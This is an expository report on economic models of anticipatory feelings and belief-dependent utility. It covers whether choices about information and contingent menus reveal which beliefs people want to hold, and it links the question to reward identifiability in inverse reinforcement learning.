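Here p is the person's belief in the first period about what will happen in the second, a(p) is how good or bad that belief feels, and E[u(z)] is the expected utility of the eventual outcome z. In the expected-utility term, a 20 percent chance of illness counts twice as much as a 10 percent chance. The function a(p) can take any shape, so a 20 percent chance might feel four times as bad as a 10 percent chance, or hardly any worse.

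This provides the assumption about feelings needed in the example of the late test result. The patient's risk was 1 percent, and the result would raise it to 16.1 percent or lower it to 0.05 percent. If a patient's dread is 100p², where p is the risk as a probability, it is 0.01 without the result and averages 0.15 with it, so the patient waits. If another patient's dread is 10√p, it is 1.00 without the result and averages 0.45 with it, so that patient phones today. Both patients have the same beliefs and get the same treatment. Later theorems show, however, that choices between signals cannot always reveal which beliefs a person wants to hold.

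Uncertainty can matter even if feelings are proportional to probability, because people compare what they get with what they expected. *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (Kőszegi, 2010) includes this effect in a more general model. In an example adapted from the paper, a job seeker is equally likely to get a great job, a mediocre one or a bad one. They hate disappointment more than they like pleasant surprises, especially the disappointment of getting the bad job when it might have been the great one. Compared with learning everything now, learning nothing lowers their expected utility by 3 units. Learning only whether it is the mediocre job lowers it by 4, because two times in three they are left with an even chance of the best or the worst job, and waiting with those odds lowers it by 6. The job seeker would therefore most like to learn everything, but would rather learn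 nothing than only whether the job is mediocre.

### Why plans reverse without present bias

Once a wait is over, nothing the person does can change the savoring or dread it brought. This alone can make people reverse their plans. In the earlier example, the person plans to have the event after 2.5 days. When the day comes, having it now is worth 100 and waiting another 2.5 days is worth 115, so they put it off again. Loewenstein gives the example of children who hoard their Halloween candy until it goes stale. Bookings limit this kind of delay. So does self-knowledge, because people who keep postponing a holiday may stop believing they will take it and lose the pleasure of looking forward to it. Present bias causes reversals in the opposite direction.

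Under uncertainty, a reversal can look more like temptation. Suppose an investor will choose next month between a safe payoff of 10 and a gamble worth 12 on average, and that expecting to gamble causes 3 units of anxiety in the meantime. Planning to gamble is worth 12 − 3 = 9, so the investor plans to take the safe 10. Next month the anxiety will be over, and the investor will prefer the gamble, 12 to 10. An investor who foresees this is anxious all month, gambles anyway and ends up with 9. They would pay up to 1 unit to commit to the safe payoff, even though they give no extra weight to the present.

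In this example, the investor's earlier expectations don't affect how good the gamble looks next month. Kőszegi also allows for cases where expectations change what people want later, so that expectations and choices depend on each other. He resolves this circularity by requiring a personal equilibrium, in which people expect to do what they will in fact want to do, given that expectation. They can be uncertain about the world, but they cannot plan on one choice knowing they will make another.

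One of Kőszegi's examples is a diner who can order a light meal or a rich one. The diner's utility, both before the meal and at the table, is:

| | Eats light | Eats rich |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to eat light | 2 | 3 |
| Expected to eat rich | 0 | 1 |

A diner gets a utility of 2 from eating light as expected and 1 from eating rich as expected. But a diner who expected to eat light would order the rich meal at the table, because it would then give a utility of 3. The diner knows this, so cannot expect to eat light. The only personal equilibrium is to expect the rich meal and eat it, for a utility of 1.

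The diner has the same preferences when planning and when ordering. At the table, they still care about their earlier expectations but can no longer change them. A learner that asked the diner for the best plan and then watched them order would see the same pattern as at the gym, and would probably mistake it for present bias.

### Can beliefs explain anything?

The main objection to all these models is that they explain too much. A modeller can attribute a patient's wish to get a test result early to curiosity, and a wish to get it late to dread. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every reward fits every behaviour if there are no restrictions on the planner, and a reward that can depend on beliefs in any way seems to give the modeller similar freedom. Economists who hold the view take the problem seriously. In his lecture slides *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*,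 Caplin (2011) recalls becoming "obsessed with testability" while working on psychology and economics.

They reply that the models do restrict behaviour once their form is fixed. For example, Loewenstein's model predicts that people will delay brief and vivid pleasures more than long or abstract ones. It also restricts how value changes with delay. Suppose ρ and φ are the same for everything a person does. The value of a brief event delayed by T, relative to having it immediately, is then e^(−ρT) plus κ times a positive number that depends only on T. Of any two brief events, the one with the higher κ therefore has the higher relative value at every delay, so their value curves can never cross.

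In the survey, the curves for the kiss and the shock cross. The kiss has the higher curve for delays of up to a year, but the shock's is far higher at ten years. This doesn't refute the model, because averages across people can cross even if no individual's curves do, and the kiss may be worth less in ten years because the film star would be older. Researchers could properly test the restriction that one person's curves don't cross by asking each person about several events.

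Kőszegi gives a more general reply, which applies even if feelings and outcomes affect each other. Anticipation can make a person's choices differ from those of someone who cares only about physical outcomes, but only if the person does at least one of three things:

- They reverse plans, as the diner does.
- They care about information that cannot change any decision.
- They have self-fulfilling expectations. For example, someone who expected to buy shoes feels their absence as a loss and buys them, while the same person, had they expected to keep the money, would feel the price as a loss and walk away.

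If a person does none of these, and there is no limit to how good outcomes can be for them, then by Theorem 3 some utility function over physical outcomes reproduces all their choices. That is why a penalty based on the pain could stand in for dread when the patient chose a date for the procedure once and could not change it later.

Narrower models rule out more behavior. Kőszegi imagines an athlete recovering from knee surgery who can train hard alone, make a half-hearted effort, or not train. Knowing that she would slack off spoils her optimism, and she does not train. If a motivating trainer replaces the half-hearted option, she trains hard alone and never uses the trainer. Caplin and Leahy's model cannot produce this switch because it treats feelings and outcomes as separate terms in a sum, so earlier expectations don't affect what she wants later. An observer who saw the switch could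 reject their model and keep Kőszegi's.

These restrictions mean that the models cannot explain just any behaviour, but they do not show that anticipation causes the behaviour in the three categories. Present bias also makes people reverse their plans, and Kőszegi notes that people whose preferences change over time may avoid information to influence their own later behaviour. The three categories are also broad, as the paper acknowledges.

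Some feelings cannot be detected from a person's own choices. Kőszegi compares someone who cares only about what happens with someone who cares only about what they expect to happen. Because their expectations are right on average, the second person can improve them only by improving outcomes, so the two make the same choices in every decision problem. They fare differently only when expectations and outcomes differ. Kőszegi therefore suggests giving some choices to a representative who knows the person's preferences. Suppose a patient's wife has seen his bad test result and treatment cannot start for a month. Telling him now makes no difference to him if he cares only about his health, but it takes away a month of hope if he cares only about his expectations.

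## The case that choices of information hide which beliefs are wanted

A patient's choices about news seem to directly reveal what they want to believe. If someone refuses a test, the obvious guess is that they want to keep thinking they are healthy. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens made a similar claim in 1982, writing that people can manipulate their own beliefs by choosing sources of information likely to confirm "desired" ones.

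Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, put this idea into a model and found that it largely fails. In the model, a person has a prior p over a finite set of states and a utility u(z) for holding each posterior z. They judge a signal Q by the average utility of the posteriors it may lead to:

U(p, Q) = Σ_s Pr(s) u(z_s)

Here z_s is the posterior after message s. The person updates by Bayes' rule and picks the signal with the highest U. The function u can have any continuous shape. If people act on what they hear, u(z) can be the utility of the best action for someone who believes z, so people who care only about outcomes are a special case.

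### Two patients who refuse the same tests

Proposition 1 in the paper is that subtracting any linear function of the posterior from u leaves every choice between signals unchanged. To prove it, give each state i a number c_i and define

v(z) = u(z) − Σ_i c_i z_i

A signal's value under v is its value under u minus the average of Σ c_i z_i. Under Bayes' rule the average posterior equals the prior, so the average of each z_i is p_i for every signal. Replacing u with v therefore lowers every signal's value by the same amount, Σ c_i p_i, and doesn't change how the signals rank.

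One patient's utility is u = 2z − z² and another's is v = −z², where z is the probability of being healthy. The two functions differ by 2z, which is linear in z.

| | Sure of illness (z = 0) | Even odds (z = 0.5) | Sure of health (z = 1) | Average with full news, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 2z − z² | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v = −z² | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.5 |

The patient with u feels better the more likely health is, and the patient with v feels worse. Yet at even odds both prefer knowing nothing to knowing everything, by exactly 0.25. They also agree about every other test, because any test makes either patient worse off by the variance of the posterior. The medical test described earlier, taken at a 1 percent risk, would make either patient worse off by 0.0014.

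We can also write u as 1 − (1 − z)², where 1 − z is the risk of illness. So, apart from a smaller scale, the patient with u is the one from the earlier example whose dread grew with the square of the risk. The patient with v dreads health in the same way. Someone with unexplained symptoms, for example, may hope for a diagnosis. Eliaz and Spiegler give the example of a patient who may have a terminal disease, where one state brings a shorter life of higher quality and the other a longer life of lower quality. Nobody else can say in advance which state the patient hopes for, and the patient's choice of tests will not reveal it.

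More data would not tell the two patients apart. The differences in value between signals are the same for both, so under Boltzmann noise they would even make mistakes equally often. Choices between signals therefore reveal the curvature of u, but not whether it is increasing or decreasing.

An assistant that only decides when to pass on true results doesn't need to know the slope, since both patients want the same service. Other decisions do depend on it, such as whom to offer counselling. A clinic that offered it to the patients at highest risk would help people who dread being ill but miss those who dread being healthy.

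### Wanting full news at one prior and none at another

Linear terms in u don't affect choices of information, so we can adjust them to make u zero at every certain belief. For both patients above, the adjusted function is z(1 − z). Full news always ends in certainty, so its adjusted value is zero at every prior. The value of getting no news at prior p is the adjusted u(p), so a person prefers ignorance to full news exactly when the adjusted u(p) is positive.

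This tightly limits how attitudes to news can vary. Eliaz and Spiegler give the example of a patient who prefers more accurate tests when nearly sure of being healthy and less accurate ones when nearly sure of being ill. When nearly sure of being healthy, the patient ranks full news above every other signal. By Proposition 2, full news must then be at least as good as every other signal at every prior, so the patient cannot prefer ignorance when nearly sure of being ill.

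The proof uses the fact that, for any belief, some test can lead to it from a confident prior. Take 10,000 patients who are each 99 percent sure of being healthy, and a test that flags all 100 who are ill and 43 who are not. A flagged patient's chance of being healthy is 43/143, or 30 percent, and everyone else is certainly healthy. Certainty is worth zero, so the test is worth 0.0143 × u(0.3). The patient prefers full news to this test, and full news is worth zero, so u(0.3) cannot be positive. Similar tests lead to every other belief, so u cannot be positive anywhere, and no signal can be worth more than full news at any prior.

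The same argument rules out a manager who asks for advice when sure of what it will be and avoids it when unsure.

Proposition 2 applies only if, near certainty, the person ranks full news above all other signals or below all of them, whereas a clinic usually sees patients accept or refuse a single test. Suppose the adjusted u is z(1 − z)(0.5 − z), which is negative when health is the likelier state and positive when illness is. The patient then prefers full news to none when confident of health, and none to full news when confident of illness, so the model can fit that pattern. But when 99 percent sure of health, this patient would prefer the test that flags 143 people in 10,000 to full news. A learner would have to offer partial tests to find out whether the model fails.

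### A taste for flattering sources

In another example, a student chooses a thesis adviser. An objective adviser always tells the truth. A lenient one praises every good thesis and a few bad ones, and a tough one criticises every bad thesis and a few good ones. The student ranks the lenient adviser first, the objective one second and the tough one last. No u can produce this ranking at every prior above one half, even if the biased advisers rarely make mistakes (Proposition 3).

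Suppose the lenient adviser praises one bad thesis in ten, and the tough adviser criticises one good thesis in ten. We can look at the student at two different levels of confidence:

- The student is two-thirds sure that the thesis is good. Of 30 such theses, 20 are good, and the lenient adviser praises those and one of the 10 bad ones. Praise therefore raises the student's belief to 20/21, while criticism proves that the thesis is bad. The student prefers this adviser to full news, so u(20/21) must be positive.
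- The student is 99.5 percent sure. Of 201 such theses, 200 are good, and the tough adviser criticises 20 of those and the one bad thesis. Criticism therefore lowers the student's belief to 20/21, while praise proves that the thesis is good. The student prefers full news to this adviser, so u(20/21) must be negative.

The two requirements contradict each other, and any other error rate leads to the same contradiction at a different pair of priors.

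Eliaz and Spiegler explain this surprising result by pointing out that a more lenient adviser gives praise more often, but a Bayesian student finds the praise less convincing. A lenient adviser seems an obvious choice for someone who wants to feel good about their work if we overlook the second effect.

### What the proofs need

Proposition 1 uses only one consequence of Bayes' rule, that the average posterior equals the prior. It holds at each prior separately, so it applies even if the learner sees each patient choose only once.

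Propositions 2 and 3 also rely on the full Bayes' rule to work out which signals lead from a given prior to a given belief. They assume that the same u applies at every prior and that the learner knows how the person would choose at priors very close to certainty. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that earlier models of patients by Kőszegi and by Caplin and Leahy avoided these contradictions because they used a fixed prior.

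A preference learner rarely sees one patient choose at many levels of risk. It could pool patients whose risks differ, but then it has to assume that they have the same u, and people with a family history of an illness may feel differently about it. So in practice Proposition 1 is the bigger obstacle.

### Three ways out

Eliaz and Spiegler find it highly intuitive that people avoid information because they fear what it may imply, and they do not conclude that feelings about beliefs are unimportant. They consider three changes to the model.

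One option is to give up expected utility over posteriors. But economists usually justify other theories of choice under risk with axioms about how people rank gambles. Because Bayes' rule is not linear, these axioms do not carry over neatly to rankings of signals, so it is unclear which theory to choose.

Another option is to let utility depend on the prior as well as the posterior, so that a 16 percent risk feels worse to someone who expected 1 percent than to someone who expected 30. Full news then no longer has the same value at every prior, and the proofs of Propositions 2 and 3 fail. But choices still cannot reveal the slope, or whether a given posterior feels better when reached from one prior than from another. It is also unclear which earlier belief should count as the prior, since each prior is itself the posterior from an earlier update.

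Eliaz and Spiegler prefer the third change, giving up Bayes' rule. In their example, a person treats every test as infallible. Suppose both patients from the table do this and start with even odds of being healthy, and the clinic offers a test that clears all healthy patients and, by mistake, half of the ill ones. Three patients in four hear that they are healthy and fully believe it. For the patient who dreads illness, the test is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, the same as no test, so they are indifferent. For the patient who dreads health, it is worth −0.75, compared with −0.25 for no test, so they refuse. Their choices now differ, and the learner could work out all of u by varying the error rates.

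This works only if the learner knows how the patient misreads tests. Otherwise, the learner can explain a refusal by either an unusual feeling or an unusual misreading. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with rewards and planners. Other economists have since kept the assumption that people follow Bayes' rule and used richer sets of choices instead.

### Linear anticipation as potential shaping

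The hidden slope has a close counterpart in IRL. The derivation that follows is original, though its main step has a precedent in robotics.

Suppose the learner includes the patient's beliefs in the state, as the late test result seemed to require. Let b be the list of the patient's probabilities for the possible states of the world. Each period the patient feels an anticipatory utility of c·b, the sum of c_i b_i. Suppose also that the patient's actions change only what they learn. Then the expected value of next period's belief b′ is b, whatever they do.

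Potential shaping adds δE[h(b′)] − h(b) to the reward. Choose h(b) = −c·b/(1 − δ). The added term is then

−δ c·b/(1 − δ) + c·b/(1 − δ) = c·b

A linear anticipatory feeling is potential shaping, so it has no effect on behaviour. For example, let the discount factor δ be 0.9 per week and let weekly dread be 10 times the risk of illness. Without the test result, a patient with a 1 percent risk feels 0.1 units of dread a week, for a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. With the result, total dread is 16.1 after a positive test and 0.05 after a negative one. The average of these two totals, weighted by how often each result occurs, is also 1.

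If the truth comes out on a fixed date and the dread ends then, the same argument works with an h that shrinks to zero by that date. Other forms of discounting would hide the feeling too, because the expected belief is the same in every future week.

The precedent comes from work on robots that gather information. In *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016) add a linear function of the robot's belief to its reward so that good policies are easier to compute. They note that this doesn't change the best policy. When the state of the world is fixed, their formula allows any linear function of the belief, including c·b.

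The result also depends on the kind of noise. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that shaping preserves behaviour only under choice rules that are unaffected by adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state. Boltzmann choice is one such rule. If a person's mistakes depended on the ratio between two values, linear dread could change how often the person made mistakes.

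Ordinary shaping shifts the total reward of every sequence from a given start equally, but linear dread does so only on average, since a patient who hears bad news today has a worse month than one who hears good news. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, account for this difference with a second transformation, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping its expected value the same. They prove that Boltzmann choices determine a reward only up to shaping and this second transformation, so linear dread stays hidden however much behaviour the learner sees.

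They also prove that noisy comparisons between whole sequences do not have the second ambiguity. So a learner could ask patients whether they would rather hear a positive result today or hear the same positive result in four weeks. Linear dread makes the early call worse, at 1.6 units a week compared with 0.1. Patients cannot make this choice for themselves, because they would have to know the result already. The wife in Kőszegi's example, who has seen her husband's result, can make it for him. Otherwise the learner has to rely on answers to hypothetical questions.

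### When the slope shows

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng and colleagues, 1999) introduced shaping and showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, it is the only change of its kind guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. Linear dread counts as shaping only because the patient's actions cannot change what is true or when it happens. If they could change either, linear dread could affect behaviour.

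Suppose a precaution would halve the patient's risk of illness. It would also halve their dread, from 0.1 to 0.05 units a week, saving 0.5 units in total. This gives a patient who dreads illness an extra reason to take the precaution, and one who dreads health a reason not to. But the learner still cannot tell how much of a patient's effort comes from dread rather than ordinary concern about being ill.

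Changing the date of an event also changes how long a person waits for it. A patient who has a painful procedure today instead of in four weeks avoids four weeks of waiting. A constant can't represent that wait, because its length depends on the patient's choice.

So in the opening example, the patient's request for an early procedure can show how strong the dread is, if the learner can rule out impatience. The request for a late test result can show only how the relationship between dread and probability curves.

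### Curiosity or a hidden use

So far the bend in u has represented feelings, but it could also come from a decision that the learner cannot see. Suppose a patient is privately deciding how much of their savings to spend on travel and how much to keep for medical care. They choose a share a between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal if they are healthy and 0 if they are ill, and lose the square of the distance from the ideal. The best share is z, their probability of being healthy, and the expected loss is z(1 − z). At even odds this loss is 0.25, and full news removes it. A second patient has no plans but is curious, with u = z². Full news is also worth 0.25 to this patient, and the two patients value every other test equally.

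The same substitution works for almost any taste for news. A function is convex if it curves upwards, so that the average of its values at two points is never below its value at their average. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, restate the well-known result that the best expected utility in any decision problem is a convex function of beliefs, and that every convex function of beliefs is the best expected utility in some decision problem. Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, found that with three states, some convex functions cannot arise exactly from a decision problem that always has a best action. But decision problems can approximate these functions as closely as we like, so a learner gains little from the exception.

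Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion by proving that, under their axioms, a taste for early news always looks the same as a wish to take a hidden action between the early date and the later one. A student who wants to know early which school will admit her may be anxious, or she may want to choose a house near the school. Ergin and Sarver also count mental preparation as a hidden action, which makes the difference between using news and having feelings about it partly a matter of definition.

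If news is free and private and a person can ignore it, it cannot make their best available decision worse. A hidden decision of this kind therefore cannot explain why they refuse it, but motives other than dread still can, such as wanting to keep their later self uninformed as a form of discipline.

Accepting a test is weaker evidence about dread, because a hidden use for the result can outweigh the dread. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that a change to a person's decision problem makes information more valuable if and only if it makes their payoff more convex in their beliefs. Suppose the patient who dreads illness also has the travel decision to make. Their total utility is (2z − z²) + (z² − z) = z, which is linear. This patient is indifferent to every test at every prior, and a learner would conclude that they neither dread the news nor have any use for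 it.

### What rankings of signals do reveal

If a hidden decision explains someone's interest in news, their choices between signals can reveal a lot about that decision. Suppose a patient will buy insurance for long-term care if their estimated risk of illness exceeds 10 percent. News is then valuable to them only if it could move that estimate across the threshold.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, proves that a finite number of comparisons between signals is enough to identify all the useful actions, apart from their names, and the beliefs at which each is best. In the insurance example, three comparisons would do:

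1. The patient gains nothing from learning whether the risk is 0 or 10 percent, so one action is best throughout that range.
2. They gain nothing from learning whether it is 10 or 100 percent, so one action is best throughout that range as well.
3. They do gain from learning whether it is 6 or 14 percent, so the two actions are different.

This is difficult to apply in practice. The comparisons in the proof depend on already knowing the answer, so a learner that did not suspect a 10 percent threshold would have to search for it. The learner would also have to establish that the patient is exactly indifferent in two cases, which takes a lot of data if choices are noisy.

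We cannot tell from rankings alone how large the stakes are, because doubling every payoff leaves the rankings unchanged. Whitmeyer shows that a finite number of facts about how much better one signal is than another is enough to determine this. Boltzmann noise would provide such facts in units of σ. Any payoff that depends on the state but not on the action would still be unknown. Averaged over a person's beliefs, such a payoff is a linear function of those beliefs, so what cannot be learned is the same as in Proposition 1. The learner can find out when a patient would buy insurance and how much the right decision is worth to them, but not how bad it would be for them to fall ill.

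These results assume that news matters only because people can act on it, and the same kind of comparison can test that assumption. Suppose a clinic can tell a patient either their exact risk, which is equally likely to be 6 or 14 percent, or only that the risk averages 10 percent. Both reports are free and private. If the patient strictly prefers the vaguer report, a hidden decision can't explain why.

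## The case that richer choices can reveal tastes for beliefs

Eliaz and Spiegler's two patients choose only between tests, so their choices never reveal their different hopes. Some economists have therefore looked for richer choices. In ordinary life, news and outcomes often arrive together. A patient who agrees to a scan may have to decide about surgery the same day, and an investor who checks an account can then trade. Choices like these can show what people would give up to avoid news and what they expect to do after hearing it.

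### Putting a price on news

The economist Yucheng Liang (not the Liang of the medical test example) developed a model called information-dependent expected utility, in which the utility of an outcome can depend on what the person learns by receiving it. To see how this helps, suppose a patient can sign one of three contracts:

- Contract A pays $100 if the patient is healthy and nothing if they are ill.
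- Contract B pays nothing if the patient is healthy and $60 if they are ill.
- Contract C pays $30 either way.

Under A and B, the payment reveals the patient's health. If utility is the sum of consumption utility and information utility, information utility is the same for A and B, so it cancels when the patient compares them. Suppose the patient is indifferent between A and B, and their consumption utility is proportional to money. Then 100p = 60(1 − p), where p is their probability of being healthy, so p is 37.5 percent and each contract pays $37.50 on average. If the patient is also indifferent between A and C, they would give up $7.50 to avoid finding out.

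This works only if the two kinds of utility add together. If the $60 matters less to patients who have just learned that they are ill, the same indifference is consistent with a different p. Liang therefore identifies beliefs in the additive case.

However, the price of the news is still an average over the possible results. Eliaz and Spiegler's two patients would name the same price. Salonia (2025) notes in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* that Liang's work confirms this limit.

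Liang's contracts can pay out in lotteries with known odds. Leonard Savage's older framework has none, so every probability has to be inferred from the person's choices. According to Salonia, Hendrik Rommeswinkel and co-authors obtained a similar result in Savage's framework in 2023. They also assume that the two kinds of utility are separable and that people keep to their plans. Neither model covers how people revise their beliefs.

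More data does not remove the need for an assumption of this kind. Lu and Rommeswinkel (2022), in *Preference for Flexibility from Incomplete Resolution of Uncertainty*, let people choose both which facts they will learn and which options they will have after learning each one. In the most general version of their model, each fact has a single value that combines how likely the person thinks it is, how good their options then are, and how much they like knowing it. They conclude that the three cannot be separated using choices alone without further axioms. For their main results, they assume that knowledge matters only for decisions, which leaves out dread.

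### Menus that carry news

Salonia uses contingent menus, in which the options a person receives are themselves news. There are three dates:

- At date 0, the person picks a contingent menu, which delivers a set of options that depends on the state of the world.
- At date 1, the person sees which menu has arrived and infers something about the state.
- At date 2, the person picks an act from the menu. An act is an option whose outcome may depend on the state, such as an investment.

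Let F_s(M) be the probability that contingent menu F delivers menu M in state s. Seeing M then gives the person the likelihood

ℓ(s) = F_s(M) / Σ_r F_r(M)

where the sum runs over all the states r. This is the content of the news, before the person combines it with their prior to get a posterior. If M arrives for certain in two of three states and never in the third, ℓ is one half, one half and zero.

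The person's tastes are u(x; ℓ), the utility of outcome x after news ℓ, so the same $100 can feel different after good news than after bad news. The preferred likelihood ℓ* is the news the person would most like to have received, among all news consistent with what they have seen. Salonia assumes that people are tempted to act as if they had received ℓ*. They cannot treat a state as possible once the evidence has ruled it out, so they face no temptation after conclusive bad news.

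Write B(f) for the expected utility of act f under the true news and the Bayesian posterior. Write D(f) for its expected utility under the preferred news and the distorted posterior that follows from it. The value of menu M is then

U(M; ℓ) = max_f [B(f) + αD(f)] − α max_g D(g)

where f and g can be any act in M, and α, which can vary with the news, is the strength of the temptation. The person either does what the distorted belief recommends, or resists and pays a cost of α times the D they forgo.

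### The investor and the banking app

One of Salonia's examples is an investor who may or may not open a banking app. In the version here, which adds numbers, the market is equally likely to be good, normal or bad. The app shows only whether the market is bad. If it is, the investor can withdraw. If it isn't, they can hold or invest more. If they never open the app, they hold.

| | Good market | Normal market | Bad market |
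|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Invest more | 20 | −32 | not available |
| Withdraw | not available | not available | 0 |

The investor also gets a pleasure of 8 from news that the market is certainly good, 4 from news that it is certainly normal, and 0 from news that it is bad. Pleasure is proportional to likelihood, so news that the market is "not bad" gives 6. Pleasure averages 4 whether or not the investor opens the app, so, like linear dread, it gives a Bayesian investor no reason to look or to look away.

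After "not bad", investing more loses 6 on average, so the investor ought to hold. But the news they would love to hear is that the market is good, and then investing more would gain 20. The total value of each plan depends on α:

| Temptation α | What happens after "not bad" | Open the app | Never open it | Open it, but commit to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Holds easily | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | Holds, at a cost of 2 | 2.7 | 1 | 4 |
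| 0.25 | Holds, at a cost of 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | Invests more and loses 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The investor never opens the app when α is 0.25 or 0.5. At 0.5 they know they would trade badly, while at 0.25 they would trade well but find it a strain.

The last column shows Salonia's main test. Before any news arrives, the investor can hand the decision to an adviser or an algorithm that will hold unless the market is bad. With only one act on the menu, the investor has no temptation to resist and is happy to look. An investor who avoids the app only because bad news hurts more than good news pleases would gain nothing from handing over the decision.

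Salonia suggests a similar test for a laboratory game in which one person, the dictator, divides $10 and only part of any gift may arrive. Dictators often decline free information about how much will arrive. In Salonia's example, a dictator gives $8 if she expects half of her gift to arrive and $9 if she expects all of it to. If she knows that she will overreact to the information, she may avoid it to keep from giving too much. An experimenter could have her fix her gift for each possible message before she sees the actual one.

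A test like this could also tell the two patients apart. After an inconclusive result, a patient who hopes to be healthy is tempted to skip the follow-up, and one who hopes to be ill is tempted to start treatment that may be unnecessary. Each would pay to remove a different option from the menu, so their choices would reveal which belief they want to hold.

### What the axioms rule out

A person's choices between contingent menus fit this model if and only if they satisfy eight axioms (Theorem 1 in Salonia's paper). Most are standard in the literature on menus and temptation, but two give the model its distinctive features.

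Standard independence requires that someone who prefers F to G also prefers a coin toss between F and H to a coin toss between G and H. This requirement is too strong for people who care about news, because mixing can change what they learn from seeing a menu. Suppose one version of the app shows the "hold or invest" screen only when the market is not bad, and another shows it in every market. If a hidden coin toss decides which version the investor gets, seeing the screen no longer rules out a bad market. Salonia therefore requires independence only when any menu that H shares with F or G conveys the same information in both.

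The other axiom limits where temptation can come from. If the same act is best under both the true news and the preferred news, adding worse options to the menu must not make the person worse off. So an investor who has received the news they most wanted should never pay to have fewer options. Someone who would pay, perhaps because they cannot resist spending what they withdraw, violates the axiom, and an observer can reject the model for them. This test is useful because present bias also makes people want to limit their options.

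### What the choices identify

Corollary 1 states that these choices identify the person's prior, preferred likelihoods, tastes u (up to a choice of scale and zero point), and α wherever the true news differs from the preferred news. Salonia attributes this identification to distorted updating, which produces posteriors that need not average to the prior.

The corollary appears to be too strong a claim about tastes, as a counterexample original to this report shows. If the investor's pleasure at a good market rises from 8 to 20 and nothing else in the example changes, average pleasure rises from 4 to 8 whether or not they open the app. Every total in the table therefore rises by 4, and no choice changes. The preferred news is still that the market is good. The extra pleasure also appears twice in the temptation part of the formula, with opposite signs, so it cancels. The same holds for every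 other contingent menu. The choices can therefore reveal which news the investor longs for and how strongly it tempts them to act, but not how much they would enjoy it.

We can see even the direction only in people who distort their beliefs and know that they do. An investor whose α is zero never needs commitment, and a naïve investor needs it but does not ask for it. Salonia cites a 2022 study by Deborah Cobb-Clark and co-authors, who found that most people with time-inconsistent preferences are at least partly aware of them. That is encouraging, but it may be easier to foresee that you will give in to temptation than that you will believe something false.

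It is also odd to say that such a person believes the distorted odds if they know the true odds well enough to resist the distortion. Salonia raises this problem and offers another reading, in which people understand the news correctly but revise their prior to suit their wishes.

The axioms also cover far more choices than anyone could make. Ten acts can form 1,023 menus, and there are about 1.07 billion ways to assign one of those menus to each of three states, even without randomness. An experimenter would have to pick a few informative comparisons, such as the investor's choice with and without commitment, and rely on the axioms for the rest.

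### Does dread distort beliefs?

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 1,714 people to test whether dread distorts beliefs. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. One tilt carried a one in three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds, whatever the participant answered. Accurate answers could earn participants up to €20, so they had a reason to report what they saw. The dangerous tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right, so a habit of answering "left" could not affect the results.

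Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the task. In all four, people were less accurate when the dangerous pattern appeared:

| People | Task | Threat | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
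| 407 | Majority colour of 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |

Across all these participants, accuracy averaged 78.1 percent for safe patterns and 69.8 percent for dangerous ones. The drop was larger when the patterns were harder to read. In the fifth experiment, with 600 people, the drop appeared again when participants stood to lose money but not when they stood to gain it, which suggests that dread distorts beliefs more than savoring does.

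The first experiment also measured how confident people were. On average, they put the probability that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.57 percent. The pattern appeared half the time, so under Bayes' rule the average should have been 50 percent. Salonia's method needs this kind of departure from Bayes' rule. The departure is statistically clear but less than one and a half percentage points.

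Could the size of the distortion reveal how strong the dread is, which the contingent menus leave open? Engelmann and colleagues set out a model in which it could. People choose how far to deceive themselves, trading calm against accuracy. Let κ be the strength of dread over the short wait, Z the badness of the shock, q its probability after a dangerous pattern, M the prize for accuracy and λ the mental cost of self-deception. The gap between a person's confidence in the right answer for safe and for dangerous patterns is then

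W = 2κqZ / (M + 2λ)

A large gap W could mean strong dread or easy self-deception, but changing the prize M would distinguish the two. Each extra unit of M raises 1/W by 1/(2κqZ), so the learner could infer the strength of the dread from how quickly the gap shrinks as the prize grows.

The data do not fit this pattern. In the experiment with losses of £0.10 or £5, the accuracy gap was 16.6 points when the prize was £0.10 and 17.0 points when it was £8. Raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 increased average reported anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Higher prizes did reduce the distortion in the dot task, where people could take up to 40 seconds, but only among those who worked harder and became more accurate. Engelmann and colleagues take this to mean that effort made the evidence clearer and left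 less room for wishful thinking.

These experiments are good evidence that a threat can distort beliefs, at least about things people glimpse on a screen. They do not test whether people foresee the distortion, because participants could neither decline to look nor commit to an answer in advance.

### When bets do not reveal beliefs

Salonia infers a person's prior from choices that amount to bets. But bets depend on how much the person values money if the event happens, as well as on how likely they think it is. The usual assumption that someone who bets on an event at long odds must think it fairly likely can therefore be wrong.

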